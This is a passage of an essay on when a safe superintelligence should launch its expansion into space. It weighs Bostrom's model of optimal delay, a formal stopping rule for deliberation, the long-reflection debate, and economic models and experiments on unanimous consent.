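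| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the extra centuries of life count for less while dying soon counts almost in full. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. In another version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once there is a finished system to study. He concludes that people should often build that system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

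If a superintelligence is already safe, there is no risk left for research to remove. So if its launch brings the medicine, more people die with every month of waiting, for no benefit.

The constant death rate overstates the loss from short waits. One in forty a year is more than three times the 0.77% of people who died in 2025, since most people are far from the ages at which death is common. Using the 2025 rate raises the best wait in the worked example from 9.4 years to about 20. The best wait for the real population should lie between the two, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

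Old and sick people lose most from a delay, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off is a reason to launch sooner. He answers the objection that a person who dies after seventy has already had a full life by arguing that old age seems dispensable mainly because it so often brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

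In *Full speed ahead!*, a post on his Substack, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and treats people as if they cared about little except their own wellbeing. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the prospect of living to a thousand. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, but he does not ask for unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban.

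Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery, and one reader complained that his analysis left out the patient's own preferences. He answered that the patient presumably does decide, and that an analysis of the odds can inform the choice. He treats the view that only existing people matter as one possible component of a more plausible ethics, and doesn't claim that it is correct by itself. His calculation is compatible with Häggström's demand for consent, and estimates what existing people lose during the time it takes to get that consent.

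### Medicine first, galaxies later

A superintelligence could develop medicines on Earth, including cures for cancer, without resources from distant galaxies, so it could do this while people discuss what should happen to the reachable universe. It could also improve its own safeguards and help to prevent wars and pandemics. Each patient could accept or refuse a treatment without waiting for eight billion others to agree. Deaths would then hardly count against waiting, because launching the probes sooner would not prevent them.

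Bostrom's results also suggest that people lose less by waiting if medicine improves. In one version of his model, with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause before launch is 6.3 years. If the annual death rate falls to one in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause becomes 18 years, or 34 years for people with a lower discount rate. He doubts that medicine would improve so quickly, since clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. But he is considering systems that fall short of superintelligence, so there is less reason for doubt when a superintelligence is already at work. Even so, if it needed ten years to get treatments to everyone, hundreds of millions of people would die in the meantime, whether or not its probes had left.

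Existing people would still lose some of the stars they could claim. If they divided the reachable universe equally, each would get about 120 billion stars, again on Ord's lowest count. A century's wait would reduce each share by the same 2,200 stars. It is hard to think of anything that loss would prevent a person from doing.

All of this assumes that the consent requirement covers only the settlement of space. If the superintelligence may do nothing until people agree about the galaxies, the medicine has to wait too. The share of existing people who would die during one year of that rule is as large as the share of the reachable universe that would be lost in 42 million years of waiting.

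With medicine available, people could accept a much longer wait, which might never end. Bostrom notes that even on the person-affecting view, a generation that prefers to wait several decades may die before then, leaving the choice to new people with their own reasons for delay. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over the timing. A superintelligence with no rivals would be under just as little pressure to begin.

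## When should deliberation stop?

Suppose a superintelligence decides each year whether to launch or to consult humanity for one more year. Waiting puts about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach, but the replies it collects might improve its plan by enough to outweigh that loss. So it waits, and the next year it faces almost the same choice. No single year removes more than about one part in five billion of the galaxies still reachable, but after ten billion years of waiting, 83% of the original 20 billion are out of reach.

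If forecasts were accurate, continuing to wait would do no harm, because each year's improvement in the plan would more than make up for that year's loss. The waiting would also have to end eventually, because a plan that would achieve half of cosmic value can at most become twice as good. If it improved only just fast enough to justify the waiting, it would become perfect after about 3.9 billion years. Half the galaxies would be out of reach by then, so the result would be about as good as launching the original plan at once.

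The danger is that forecasts will be slightly too hopeful. If the superintelligence expects each coming year to improve the plan by one part in a billion, and the improvement never arrives, it can keep waiting until there is nothing left to use. Nobody can measure a plan's quality to one part in five billion, so a faint bias towards hearing more opinions is enough to prolong the discussion, and the yearly loss is too small to counteract this bias.

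### Wine, charity and torture

Philosophers have several puzzles in which a series of reasonable-looking delays ends badly. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints one that John Pollock published in 1983. Unlike ordinary fine wine, which eventually goes bad, a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Any evening is too early to drink it, since it would taste better the next day, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

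Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) turned this into a problem for people who want to do as much good as possible. In Clark's version, from *Paradoxes from A to Z* (2012), a donor sets up a fund that will eventually be spent on fighting famine and poverty. The fund grows faster than the need for it, and the world will last for ever. Whatever date the donor picks, a later one would help more people, but a fund that never pays out helps nobody.

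*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which waiting is painful. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. The man accepts, gets the same offer the next evening, accepts again, and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake was to judge each offer without considering what he would do about the later ones. If he could bind himself to stop after some number of days, no number would be best, but any would be better than never stopping. Arntzenius and colleagues add that people who cannot bind themselves may come to ruin in such cases without choosing irrationally.

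When there is no best date, one response is to settle for a good one. Schmidtz (1992) describes this as using a different stopping rule. In a cafeteria, an optimiser looks at every dish before choosing, while a "satisficer" takes the first meal that is good enough. Clark thinks the donor should satisfice, but not by taking the first acceptable date. The fund will eventually be large enough to end famine and poverty altogether, and that is a sensible time to spend it. Pollock himself later argued that there may be no best plan for a person's life, so people should adopt a good one and improve it when they find something better. A superintelligence could work this way before launch, but it would still need a reason to launch on one day and not the next.

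The superintelligence's problem differs from those of the wine and the charity because a plan for the reachable universe cannot become better than perfect, and the universe it is meant for is shrinking. It exactly matches the case of the ordinary bottle, which Pollock mentions only for contrast and which improves, peaks and then spoils. *The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the EA Forum, notes that the charity also has a best date to spend its money if the world's problems are finite or if the stars will eventually burn out. A donor who values later benefits less can compare the fund's yearly growth with the yearly discount.

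The essay also describes a donor who cares only about the people alive when he makes a decision. In 2017 he plans to invest for fifty years, because the fund will double and many of those people will still be alive to benefit. In 2067 he cares about the people alive then, and investing for another fifty years looks best for them. He repeats this until the end of the universe, and nobody he wanted to help in 2017 gets anything. If a superintelligence asked each generation whether to wait a little longer, every generation could say yes.

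The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a different difficulty, that of the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer. He wears a device that runs an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so taking the money always seems right. At 1,000, though, he is in agony and would rather have stayed at 0. He cannot rank the settings from best to worst, because he prefers each one to the one just below it but prefers 0 to 1,000.

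A committee that treated the loss of three galaxies a year as nothing could keep extending deliberation until most of the reachable universe was lost. But the superintelligence can count the galaxies lost and compare any launch date with any other. Its preferences need not be circular, with each later date preferred to the one before it but the first preferred to the last.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think that even the self-torturer could do something similar. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain this argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Over many trials, the self-torturer might describe one setting as "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. The settings would then differ after all, and at some point the money would stop being worth the extra pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of a smoker for whom each cigarette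 has the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. The smoker faces the same trade-off every time, so there is no point at which the next cigarette stops being worth the risk.

A constant yearly chance of catastrophe resembles the risk a smoker takes with each cigarette. But unlike the smoker, who enjoys every cigarette equally, the superintelligence eventually learns less from each year of deliberation than from the year before, so it should still stop at some point.

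### The stopping rule

Let q(T) be the fraction of cosmic value that the plan would achieve after T years of deliberation. As before, r is the loss rate. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year, while waiting, of a catastrophe that destroys the prospect altogether. The expected value of launching after T years, as a fraction of today's cosmic value, is

q(T) × e^(−(r + h)T)

The exponential combines the share of the galaxies still within reach with the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet. One more year multiplies it by about 1 − (r + h). If the plan improves by a proportion g during that year, the wait is worthwhile as long as g is greater than r + h. This is the break-even rule applied to one year at a time, with the hazard added. The superintelligence should launch when

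q′(T) / q(T) = r + h

where q′(T) is the rate at which the plan is improving. In words, deliberation should stop when the proportional yearly gain in quality has fallen to the loss rate plus the hazard rate.

Looking only one year ahead works if the gains from further deliberation shrink steadily. If progress comes in bursts, a superintelligence that does this might launch during a century of little progress, just before a breakthrough. To avoid this, it would have to compare launching now with launching at every later date.

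For an example, suppose that

q(T) = 1 − 0.5e^(−T/1000)

A launch today would achieve half of cosmic value, and deliberation halves the shortfall about every 700 years. The first year of deliberation improves the plan by one part in a thousand, more than five million times the loss rate. After a thousand years, the yearly improvement is still more than two parts in ten thousand.

With no hazard, the gain from further deliberation falls to 1.8 parts in ten billion after about 14,800 years. By then the plan is within two parts in ten million of perfect, and a little under three parts in a million of the galaxies have been lost. Together, these shortfalls reduce cosmic value by about three parts in a million.

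The best wait isn't very sensitive to the loss rate. Rival civilisations 200 million years away would make the rate about forty times higher, but the best wait would still be 11,100 years. There is a best date to stop deliberating because the retreat of the galaxies causes a tiny loss. If the loss rate were exactly zero, there would be no such date. The plan would keep getting closer to perfect without ever reaching it, and the superintelligence would be in the same position as the owner of the EverBetter Wine.

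### A small chance of catastrophe

A hazard of 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, changes the example much more. The best wait falls to about 1,700 years, when the plan would achieve 91% of cosmic value. There is a 16% chance that a catastrophe happens first, which lowers the expected value to about 77% of cosmic value. Waiting is still better than launching at once, which would achieve 50%.

| Hazard per year | Best wait | Quality of the plan at launch | Chance of catastrophe first | Expected share of cosmic value |
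|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,800 years | 99.99998% | None | 99.9997% |
| 0.0001% | 6,200 years | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| 0.001% | 3,900 years | 99.0% | 3.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.01% | 1,700 years | 90.9% | 15.7% | 76.7% |
| 0.05% | 400 years | 66.7% | 18.4% | 54.4% |
| 0.1% or more | Launch at once | 50% | None | 50% |

Even the smallest hazard in the table, one in a million a year, is more than 5,000 times the loss rate. A superintelligence that accounted for the lost galaxies but overlooked the hazard could therefore wait far too long. If it waited 14,800 years when the true hazard was 0.01% a year, it would have only a 23% chance of launching at all, and it would have done better to launch its half-good plan on the first day.

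Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* cites two of Ord's estimates that give an idea of realistic hazards. Ord puts the risk of extinction at one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first, or about 0.01% and 0.18% a year if spread evenly. At the higher rate, the superintelligence in the example should launch at once.

But Ord thinks that humans create most of this risk, and a safe superintelligence could reduce it while it waits, just as it could supply medicine. If a consent requirement forbids it to do anything until people agree, it can't reduce the risk. The rule should also leave out dangers that a launch wouldn't end. Probes in other galaxies would survive a war on Earth, but they would carry any hidden fault in the superintelligence that built them.

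### The long reflection

Some philosophers propose a long reflection, in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would deliberate for a long time before irreversibly shaping the cosmos. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists the lengths that have been suggested. Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)" in *The Precipice* (2020), and Hilary Greaves and her colleagues of perhaps tens of thousands of years. The writer Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill perhaps a million.

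In another interview, which Stocker quotes, MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years considering what is valuable. His reason is that people have so often been confident and badly wrong. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery even though he was brilliant and took morality seriously. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally serious mistakes.

A million-year delay would put less than 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach. Staying safe for that long is a much bigger problem. To keep the total chance of catastrophe below 1%, the annual risk would have to stay below one in a million for a 10,000-year reflection and below one in a hundred million for a million-year one. If the annual risk were one in 100,000, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding catastrophe for a million years. This is why Ord and MacAskill want people to remove nearly all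 the risk before the reflection begins.

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, doubts that this order is possible. He thinks people need more than time to think, because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, are easy to manipulate, and care a great deal about status without admitting it. They could make a mistake early in the reflection and never recover, or end it too soon because they felt sure of themselves. On this view, humanity becomes safe only near the end of the process, so deliberation is itself a hazard in the early centuries.

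Ord replied in the comments that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and he is encouraged by three thousand years of moral progress, much of it the work of a few scattered thinkers. He wrote that the reflection would ideally last thousands of years, and at most millions, because after that an appreciable fraction of the future would be lost. Any remaining hazard would sharply lower that limit.

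Ord also said he had imagined the reflection happening before anyone built a superintelligence. If a safe one already exists, humanity has made one of the choices the reflection was supposed to examine, though it can still reflect on what to do with the galaxies.

### Could it go on for ever?

The economist Robin Hanson, who led the work on grabby civilisations, thinks that a long reflection might never end. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) begins by observing that irreversible change is quite normal. Many small choices by people who influence one another add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could undo without enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something like a world government, much more intrusive than anything needed to prevent nuclear war.

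People would grow used to living under the reflection, and many would come to think that a static world devoted to discussing values was the right kind of world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so. Hanson sees a real possibility that it would then continue forever.

Ord calls this an attack on a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They want to delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people have studied each one and found the risk acceptable.

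This is a fair answer to the complaint about world government, but it doesn't address the veto. Ord wants to delay settling the galaxies, among other steps, and somebody has to decide when the delay has lasted long enough. He would prefer the reflection to have no formal structure, like philosophy over the past three thousand years. That would prevent any official body from holding a veto, but it also means that none could end the reflection.

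An endless delay would also be easier to maintain in the superintelligence's case than in Hanson's. If the only party able to settle the galaxies is already waiting for permission, nobody has to police the rest of the world to stop the expansion. Everything else can keep changing, so people have less reason to feel restricted or to lift the restriction. For most of history, people lived in societies that changed little within a lifetime, which suggests that they could tolerate a very long wait.

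Stocker also objects that people cannot reach the long reflection without first making the decisions it is meant to guide. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and answering the deepest moral questions might require people with artificially enhanced minds. Both changes are large and possibly irreversible, and those who made them might later wish they had reflected first.

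He also doubts that the reflection would last. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and each would have to give up gains for the sake of people further away in time than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Anyone who expected a large reward for reaching the stars first would be tempted to break the agreement, and the more likely a breach seemed, the less others would gain by keeping to it. A superintelligence that nobody could outrun would remove much of this temptation, and its medicine would make the wait easier to bear. Neither would stop aliens from expanding, because the agreement would not bind them.

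Stocker also doubts that there is any answer to find, and this is harder to set aside. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some good ways of life exclude one another. Athens offered its citizens political participation and personal liberty, Sparta offered discipline and shared service, and no city could have had all of these. If values conflict in this way, there will come a point when further talk no longer improves the plan, even though people still disagree. Under the stopping rule, that is the time to launch. If reflection had to continue until people agreed, it would never end.

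People might not want deliberation to stop. If humanity really could carry on a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years, Stocker asks, "why would we ever want to stop?" People who enjoy the discussion for its own sake benefit from it every year, whether or not it improves the plan, and this benefit need not shrink. It is legitimate to count this benefit, but people can also get it by continuing the discussion after the launch.

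### Reflecting faster

*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), an essay by a colleague of the Forethought researchers, proposes a shorter reflection with the same purpose as the long reflection. It argues that once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, AI might make more progress on these questions in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

The essay uses population ethics to show how much might depend on the answers. On one leading theory, the best future might contain enormous numbers of minds that are barely happy. On another, a life counts as good only if its welfare is above some threshold, and those same minds would make the future terrible. A civilisation that acted on the wrong theory could lose nearly everything of value, or create a future worse than an empty one.

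If deliberation in the worked example went a thousand times faster, the shortfall in the plan would halve every eight months. With a hazard of 0.01% a year, the best wait would be eight and a half years. The chance of a catastrophe during that time would be less than 0.1%, and the plan would be nearly perfect by then. With no hazard, the best wait would be about 22 years.

Stocker considered a similar idea in 2020. All human thinking to date amounts to about 10³⁶ computations. A planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second, so it might finish the reflection within days. He objected that people might make their worst mistakes while building the machine, but that stage is over once a safe superintelligence exists.

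Deliberating faster doesn't help if the reasoning goes wrong. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* points out that any step in an argument may contain an error, so a long chain of reasoning that is never tested against experience is likely to end in a mistake. He would rather reflect while expanding than delay the expansion. A commenter on Dai's essay adds that the result may depend on accidents, such as which books someone reads first. The commenter compares moral reflection to choosing a career. A student may be sure she wants to be a doctor, train for ten years, and find out in her first month on the job that she hates it.

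If these critics are right, the quality curve in the example is too optimistic. It might level off well short of perfection or even turn downwards, in which case the best time to stop would come earlier. Expanding while reflecting would avoid the delay, but it would start the expansion that people had asked to decide about.

Faster machines also speed up only the work that machines can do. A few years may be enough for a superintelligence to find the best plan, but if it is waiting for eight billion people to make up their minds, they still have to read, argue and change their views at human speed. Dai expects the flaws he lists to be hard to fix even with AI's help. Enhancing people's minds might speed them up, but they would have to agree to that first.

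## What happens if everyone must agree?

Suppose that all eight billion people have finished reading and arguing, and the superintelligence asks each of them to vote yes or no. Under a unanimity rule, a single no stops the launch. If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 people will refuse, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 10³⁴⁷⁴.

If each of n people refuses with probability p, the chance of unanimity is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For an even chance of unanimity, pn must be about 0.69. With eight billion people, p would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

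If a vote fails, the superintelligence could ask again the next year. The table assumes that it does, and that everyone decides afresh each time.

| Chance that a person refuses | Expected refusals | Chance of unanimity | Average wait with one vote a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 3,000 years |
| 1 in 400 million | 20 | 1 in 490 million | 490 million years |
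| 1 in 300 million | 27 | 1 in 380 billion | 380 billion years |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁴ | 10³⁴⁷⁴ years |

A wait of 3,000 years loses about one part in two million of the reachable universe, and a wait of 490 million years loses about 8%. After 380 billion years, every galaxy outside the Local Group has long been out of reach. So if the refusal rate rises from one in a billion to a little over three in a billion, the delay goes from harmless to losing nearly all of the reachable universe.

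In reality, someone who refuses this year will probably refuse next year too. If refusers never change their minds, a vote can succeed only when no refuser is alive. If one person in a billion is a refuser, this raises the average wait from thousands of years to tens of thousands, which is still a tiny loss.

People also influence one another, so refusals can cluster, which makes unanimity more likely at the same average refusal rate. If the 8,000 expected refusals came entirely from a 1% chance that a movement of 800,000 people would refuse together, there would be a 99% chance that nobody refused. But among eight billion people there would surely also be some who refused on their own, and any one of them would prevent unanimity.

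The superintelligence could also try to change people's minds. If 8,000 people refused at first and each round of talks won over nine in ten of those still refusing, there would be a 92% chance that nobody was still refusing after five rounds. But if even 1% of the original refusers could never be persuaded, 80 people would still refuse no matter how many rounds it held.

### Principles and prices

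Some holdouts object on principle, and no offer would change their minds. They would object under any rule, but a unanimity rule gives them a veto. It also gives other people a reason to hold out for better terms, because the launch needs every person's agreement.

The superintelligence would have reason to offer a single holdout a galaxy in return for consent, since four months of waiting would lose just as much. But if all 8.2 billion people learned that refusing got them a galaxy, giving them all one would use up 41% of the reachable universe. If each person got three galaxies, the number lost to a single year's delay, there would not be enough.

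It would also be hard to tell people who would never agree from people who are holding out for a better offer. Someone who would agree in exchange for a galaxy does better by pretending that no offer would be enough, at least until they are offered the galaxy.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of how many people should have to agree to a decision. They imagined someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which decisions would come up or which side he would be on. Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* explains the two costs this person has to weigh.

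External costs are the harm a member of a group suffers from decisions that go against his interests. They are highest if any one member can decide for everybody, and they fall as more members must agree. Under unanimity they are zero, because he can veto anything that would harm him.

Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They are lowest when one person can decide alone and highest under unanimity, when every member can hold out for concessions. The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs, and often requires less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise with group size, and faster under stricter rules. They concluded that unanimity may suit small groups but not large ones.

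When a superintelligence asks for consent, a year's delay loses almost nothing, while anyone who is outvoted could lose the world they live in. Both facts favour a stricter rule than a parliament would use, provided that the delay eventually ends. Buchanan and Tullock also assumed that a constitution would limit what a majority could do to everyone else. Miller and Vanberg point out that unanimity may be best for decisions without such limits, and the choice of what to do with the reachable universe has fewer limits than almost any other. But with eight billion people, decision costs are also about as high as they could be.

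Any rule weaker than unanimity binds some people who never authorised it. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) argues that institutions should admit this instead of describing majority rule as consent.

Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity blocks projects that would help many people a great deal and harm a few slightly. Miller and Vanberg reply that if the gains exceed the losses, the winners can compensate the losers, and then everyone has a reason to agree. This is right in principle, but in practice somebody has to find out how much each loser would lose, and the obvious way is to ask them.

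### When only you know what you want

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each person places a positive or negative value on a yes, and only they know that value. The values are independent, so knowing one person's doesn't help you predict another's. They proved that, under very mild further conditions, the probability of an efficient yes (one whose total benefits exceed its total costs) goes to zero as the group grows.

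Their theorem covers every voting or payment scheme that meets three requirements listed in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026). Nobody gains by lying about how much they value the outcome (incentive compatibility), nobody expects to end up worse off by taking part (individual rationality), and any compensation has to come from within the group (budget balance).

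Unanimous agreement is hard to reach in a large group, even when payments could in principle make the launch acceptable to everyone. Suppose half the people would gain 3 units from the launch and the other half would lose 1. The average gain is 1 unit per person, so going ahead is efficient. If each winner pays 1 unit to a loser, the winners still gain 2, the losers break even, and nobody has a reason to refuse.

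But a winner who claims to be a loser receives 1 unit instead of paying it, and ends up with 4. In a group of three, this lie might stop the plan, so winners have a reason to be honest. In a group of a million, one more claim makes almost no difference to whether the plan goes ahead, so lying carries almost no risk. Everyone then asks for compensation and nobody pays for it. To make honesty worthwhile, a scheme would have to give people who say they will win the same 1 unit it gives people who say they will lose, which would leave no one to provide it.

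Agreement can fail even when nobody doubts that the plan is good. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everybody knows that agreement would be efficient, yet its probability goes to zero as the group grows. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) describes a similar conflict for public goods, where a scheme that provides a good whenever its total value exceeds its cost can't also be truthful, voluntary and self-financing.

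Neighbours and friends tend to want similar things, so people's values are not independent. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) allows for this. In its model, each person may know a lot about the people nearby, as long as this reveals almost nothing about people further away. The paper requires the scheme to be anonymous, so the result depends on how many people report each preference and not on who they are. It also requires large groups to reach decisions close to the one an infinitely large group would reach.

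As the group grows, the outcome becomes independent of what its members want. A large group that may not force anything on anyone must therefore stay close to the status quo, and if it makes a big change, it violates somebody's rights. For the superintelligence, staying close to the status quo means waiting to launch. The only alternative is a launch that would go ahead whatever people said, which would leave little point in asking them.

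Lehrer and Neeman cite the American oil industry as evidence. When several landowners sit above one oil field, each has a reason to pump fast before the neighbours do, but all of them could earn more by running the field as a single unit, as people in the industry generally agreed. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not fully under joint management. These negotiations involved far fewer people than the eight billion whose agreement a superintelligence might need, and they were about money, which is easy to divide.

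### Demands that sometimes stick

Agreement can be slow even when nobody has secrets. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study a model in which everyone has all the relevant information and delay benefits no one. Delays can still arise because negotiators can commit themselves to a minimum demand, for example by promising voters at home that they will accept nothing less.

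In the model, n players divide a pie worth 1, and each round has three steps:

1. Each player announces a minimum share and vows to reject anything smaller.
2. Chance decides which vows hold. Each one sticks with probability ρ, and otherwise the player has a "loophole", such as a new piece of evidence that gives them an excuse to back down.
3. A randomly chosen player proposes a division and everyone votes on it.

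If the proposal fails, the players start a new round, and the pie is worth less to them because they are impatient.

Suppose there are three players, half of all vows stick, and each round of delay shrinks the pie by 10%. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing theirs alone), everyone demands 45% of the pie. The demands add up to more than the whole, and the players can agree only if at least two of the three vows fail, which happens half the time. If exactly one vow holds, its maker gets 45% and the others get 27% each. On average, delay wastes 9% of the pie.

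A player gains nothing by asking for less in order to get a deal more often. To fit alongside another player's 45%, it would have to lower its demand to 27%, which it can expect anyway by waiting for the next round. It would also give up the chance of being the one whose vow holds.

Miettinen and Vanberg prove that under unanimity an equilibrium like this always exists, for any number of players. An equilibrium without delay, in which everyone demands an equal share, exists only if

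ρ ≥ ((n − 1) / (2n − 1))^(1 / (n − 1))

When ρ is lower than this, every equilibrium involves some delay. A player gains by asking for more than an equal share once the chance that somebody else's vow fails, which would free up some of the pie, is higher than about a half. With three players, at least 63% of vows have to stick to prevent this. With eight billion, no more than one vow in 11.5 billion may fail. The figure for refusals is the same because both cases require about an even chance that a rare event happens to none of eight billion people.

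In the toughest equilibrium, the players reach a deal only if at most one vow sticks. The chance of this in any round is

(1 − ρ)^n + nρ(1 − ρ)^(n − 1)

This formula does not include the players' patience, which can greatly lengthen delays in other models. The table uses the mild case of ρ = 0.1, in which nine in ten vows fail.

| Parties | Chance of a deal in each round | Average wait at one round a year | Share of vows that must stick for an equilibrium without delay |
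|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 1 year | 63% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 1.4 years | 92% |
| 100 | 0.032% | 3,100 years | 99.3% |
| 193 (the member states of the United Nations) | 0.0000033% | 30 million years | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴² % | 5 × 10⁴³ years | 99.93% |

A hundred delegates would take thousands of years to agree, and almost none of the reachable universe would be lost in that time. If every member of the United Nations sent one delegate, agreement would take 30 million years and about half a percent of the reachable universe would be lost. A thousand delegates would never agree. If half the vows held instead of a tenth, even ten delegates would have only a 1% chance of a deal each round.

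In an earlier version of *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) quote the economist Martin Weitzman's suggestion that negotiating costs rise at least in proportion to the number of parties. In the toughest equilibrium, which is the worst case, the wait grows far faster than that. There can also be equilibria in which fewer vows have to fail, and the model does not predict which one people will end up in.

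Under any rule weaker than unanimity, even one that requires all but one player to agree, the only equilibrium is immediate agreement with no tough demands. The proposer can leave out whoever asks for the most, so each player tries to ask for a little less than someone else, as shops do in a price war.

So excusing one person is enough in the model. But it would not help in the earlier count, where 8,000 people refuse whatever the others do. A rule that excused 10,000 people, or one in 800,000, would solve both problems at that refusal rate.

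The model leaves out the harm that real decisions under a weaker rule can do to people who are outvoted, as Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge. In the model, the worst that can happen to an excluded player is to get no pie. They think their results fit the record of several international bodies that need everyone's agreement. A single member kept the World Trade Organization from meeting a deadline on patent rules in December 2002, and the European Union has often been stuck on sensitive matters since it took in many new members in 2004. These cases fit the results but are a weak test of them, since larger bodies also have more to disagree about.

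Holding rounds more often can help, because vows have less time to fail before each vote. With almost no pause between rounds, an equilibrium without delay always exists. But if each of eight billion people found a loophole once a year on average, the rounds would have to be less than three milliseconds apart, so machines would have to vote on people's behalf. The toughest equilibrium also still exists at that pace, and in it the wait for a deal becomes endless.

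### Unanimity in the laboratory

In experiments, people agree more often than these models might suggest, but unanimity still slows them down. Miller and Vanberg put 48 Oxford students into groups of three and gave each group £20 to divide. Every student proposed a division and voted on all the proposals, and then a computer picked which proposal's vote would count. If that proposal failed, the pot shrank by 10% and the group tried again. The students played 15 times with changing partners. Half the students needed a majority to pass a proposal, and the rest needed all three votes.

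Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals had enough votes to pass, compared with 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap arises because unanimity requires three people to agree instead of two. But the students were also more demanding when they had a veto. In the standard theory, players should accept about 30% of the pot. Students turned down offers at that level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. Above 31%, nine in ten accepted under either rule.

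Holding out earned the students very little. In the few cases where a refusal under unanimity led to a second round, students who had refused offers averaging 28% of the pot were then offered 32%. The pot had shrunk to £18 by then, so the new offer was worth only about 16 pence more.

The veto did protect people. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of the proposals gave at least one student nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each student at least 30%.

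Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the experiment with 101 students in groups of three or seven. This time, the pot halved after each failure.

| First-round proposals with enough votes to pass | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules. But unanimity made no more difference in groups of seven than in groups of three, contrary to what Buchanan and Tullock expected. The veto also didn't make individuals tougher overall. In groups of seven, students who were offered something, but less than an equal share, accepted it 75% of the time under unanimity and 51% under majority rule. Proposals failed more often under unanimity mainly because more people had to say yes.

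This means a unanimous vote of all humanity could fail even if nobody is especially greedy. Students in the groups of seven accepted 91% of the proposals put to them under unanimity. If people accepted the superintelligence's offer at the same rate, 720 million would refuse it. The real acceptance rate could be much lower or higher, since students dividing up £50 have no moral objection to the money.

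The students also could not talk to each other. In another experiment, *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, participants could talk, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone made a proposal. Requiring unanimity, which gives each member a veto, led groups to talk longer and so take more of this risk. Humanity would face a similar hazard during a long deliberation.

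In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rule. They describe the results as consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's model.

Private information gives people another reason to refuse. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) analyses a game in which a proposer has two chances to win over two other players, each of whom privately knows how well they would do without a deal. Voting no the first time suggests that a player would do well without one. This helps the player under unanimity, because the proposer has to make them a better offer, but backfires under majority rule, because the proposer can turn to the other player instead. When each player has a veto, the proposer therefore has to offer more to win them over, and will more often risk an offer that fails.

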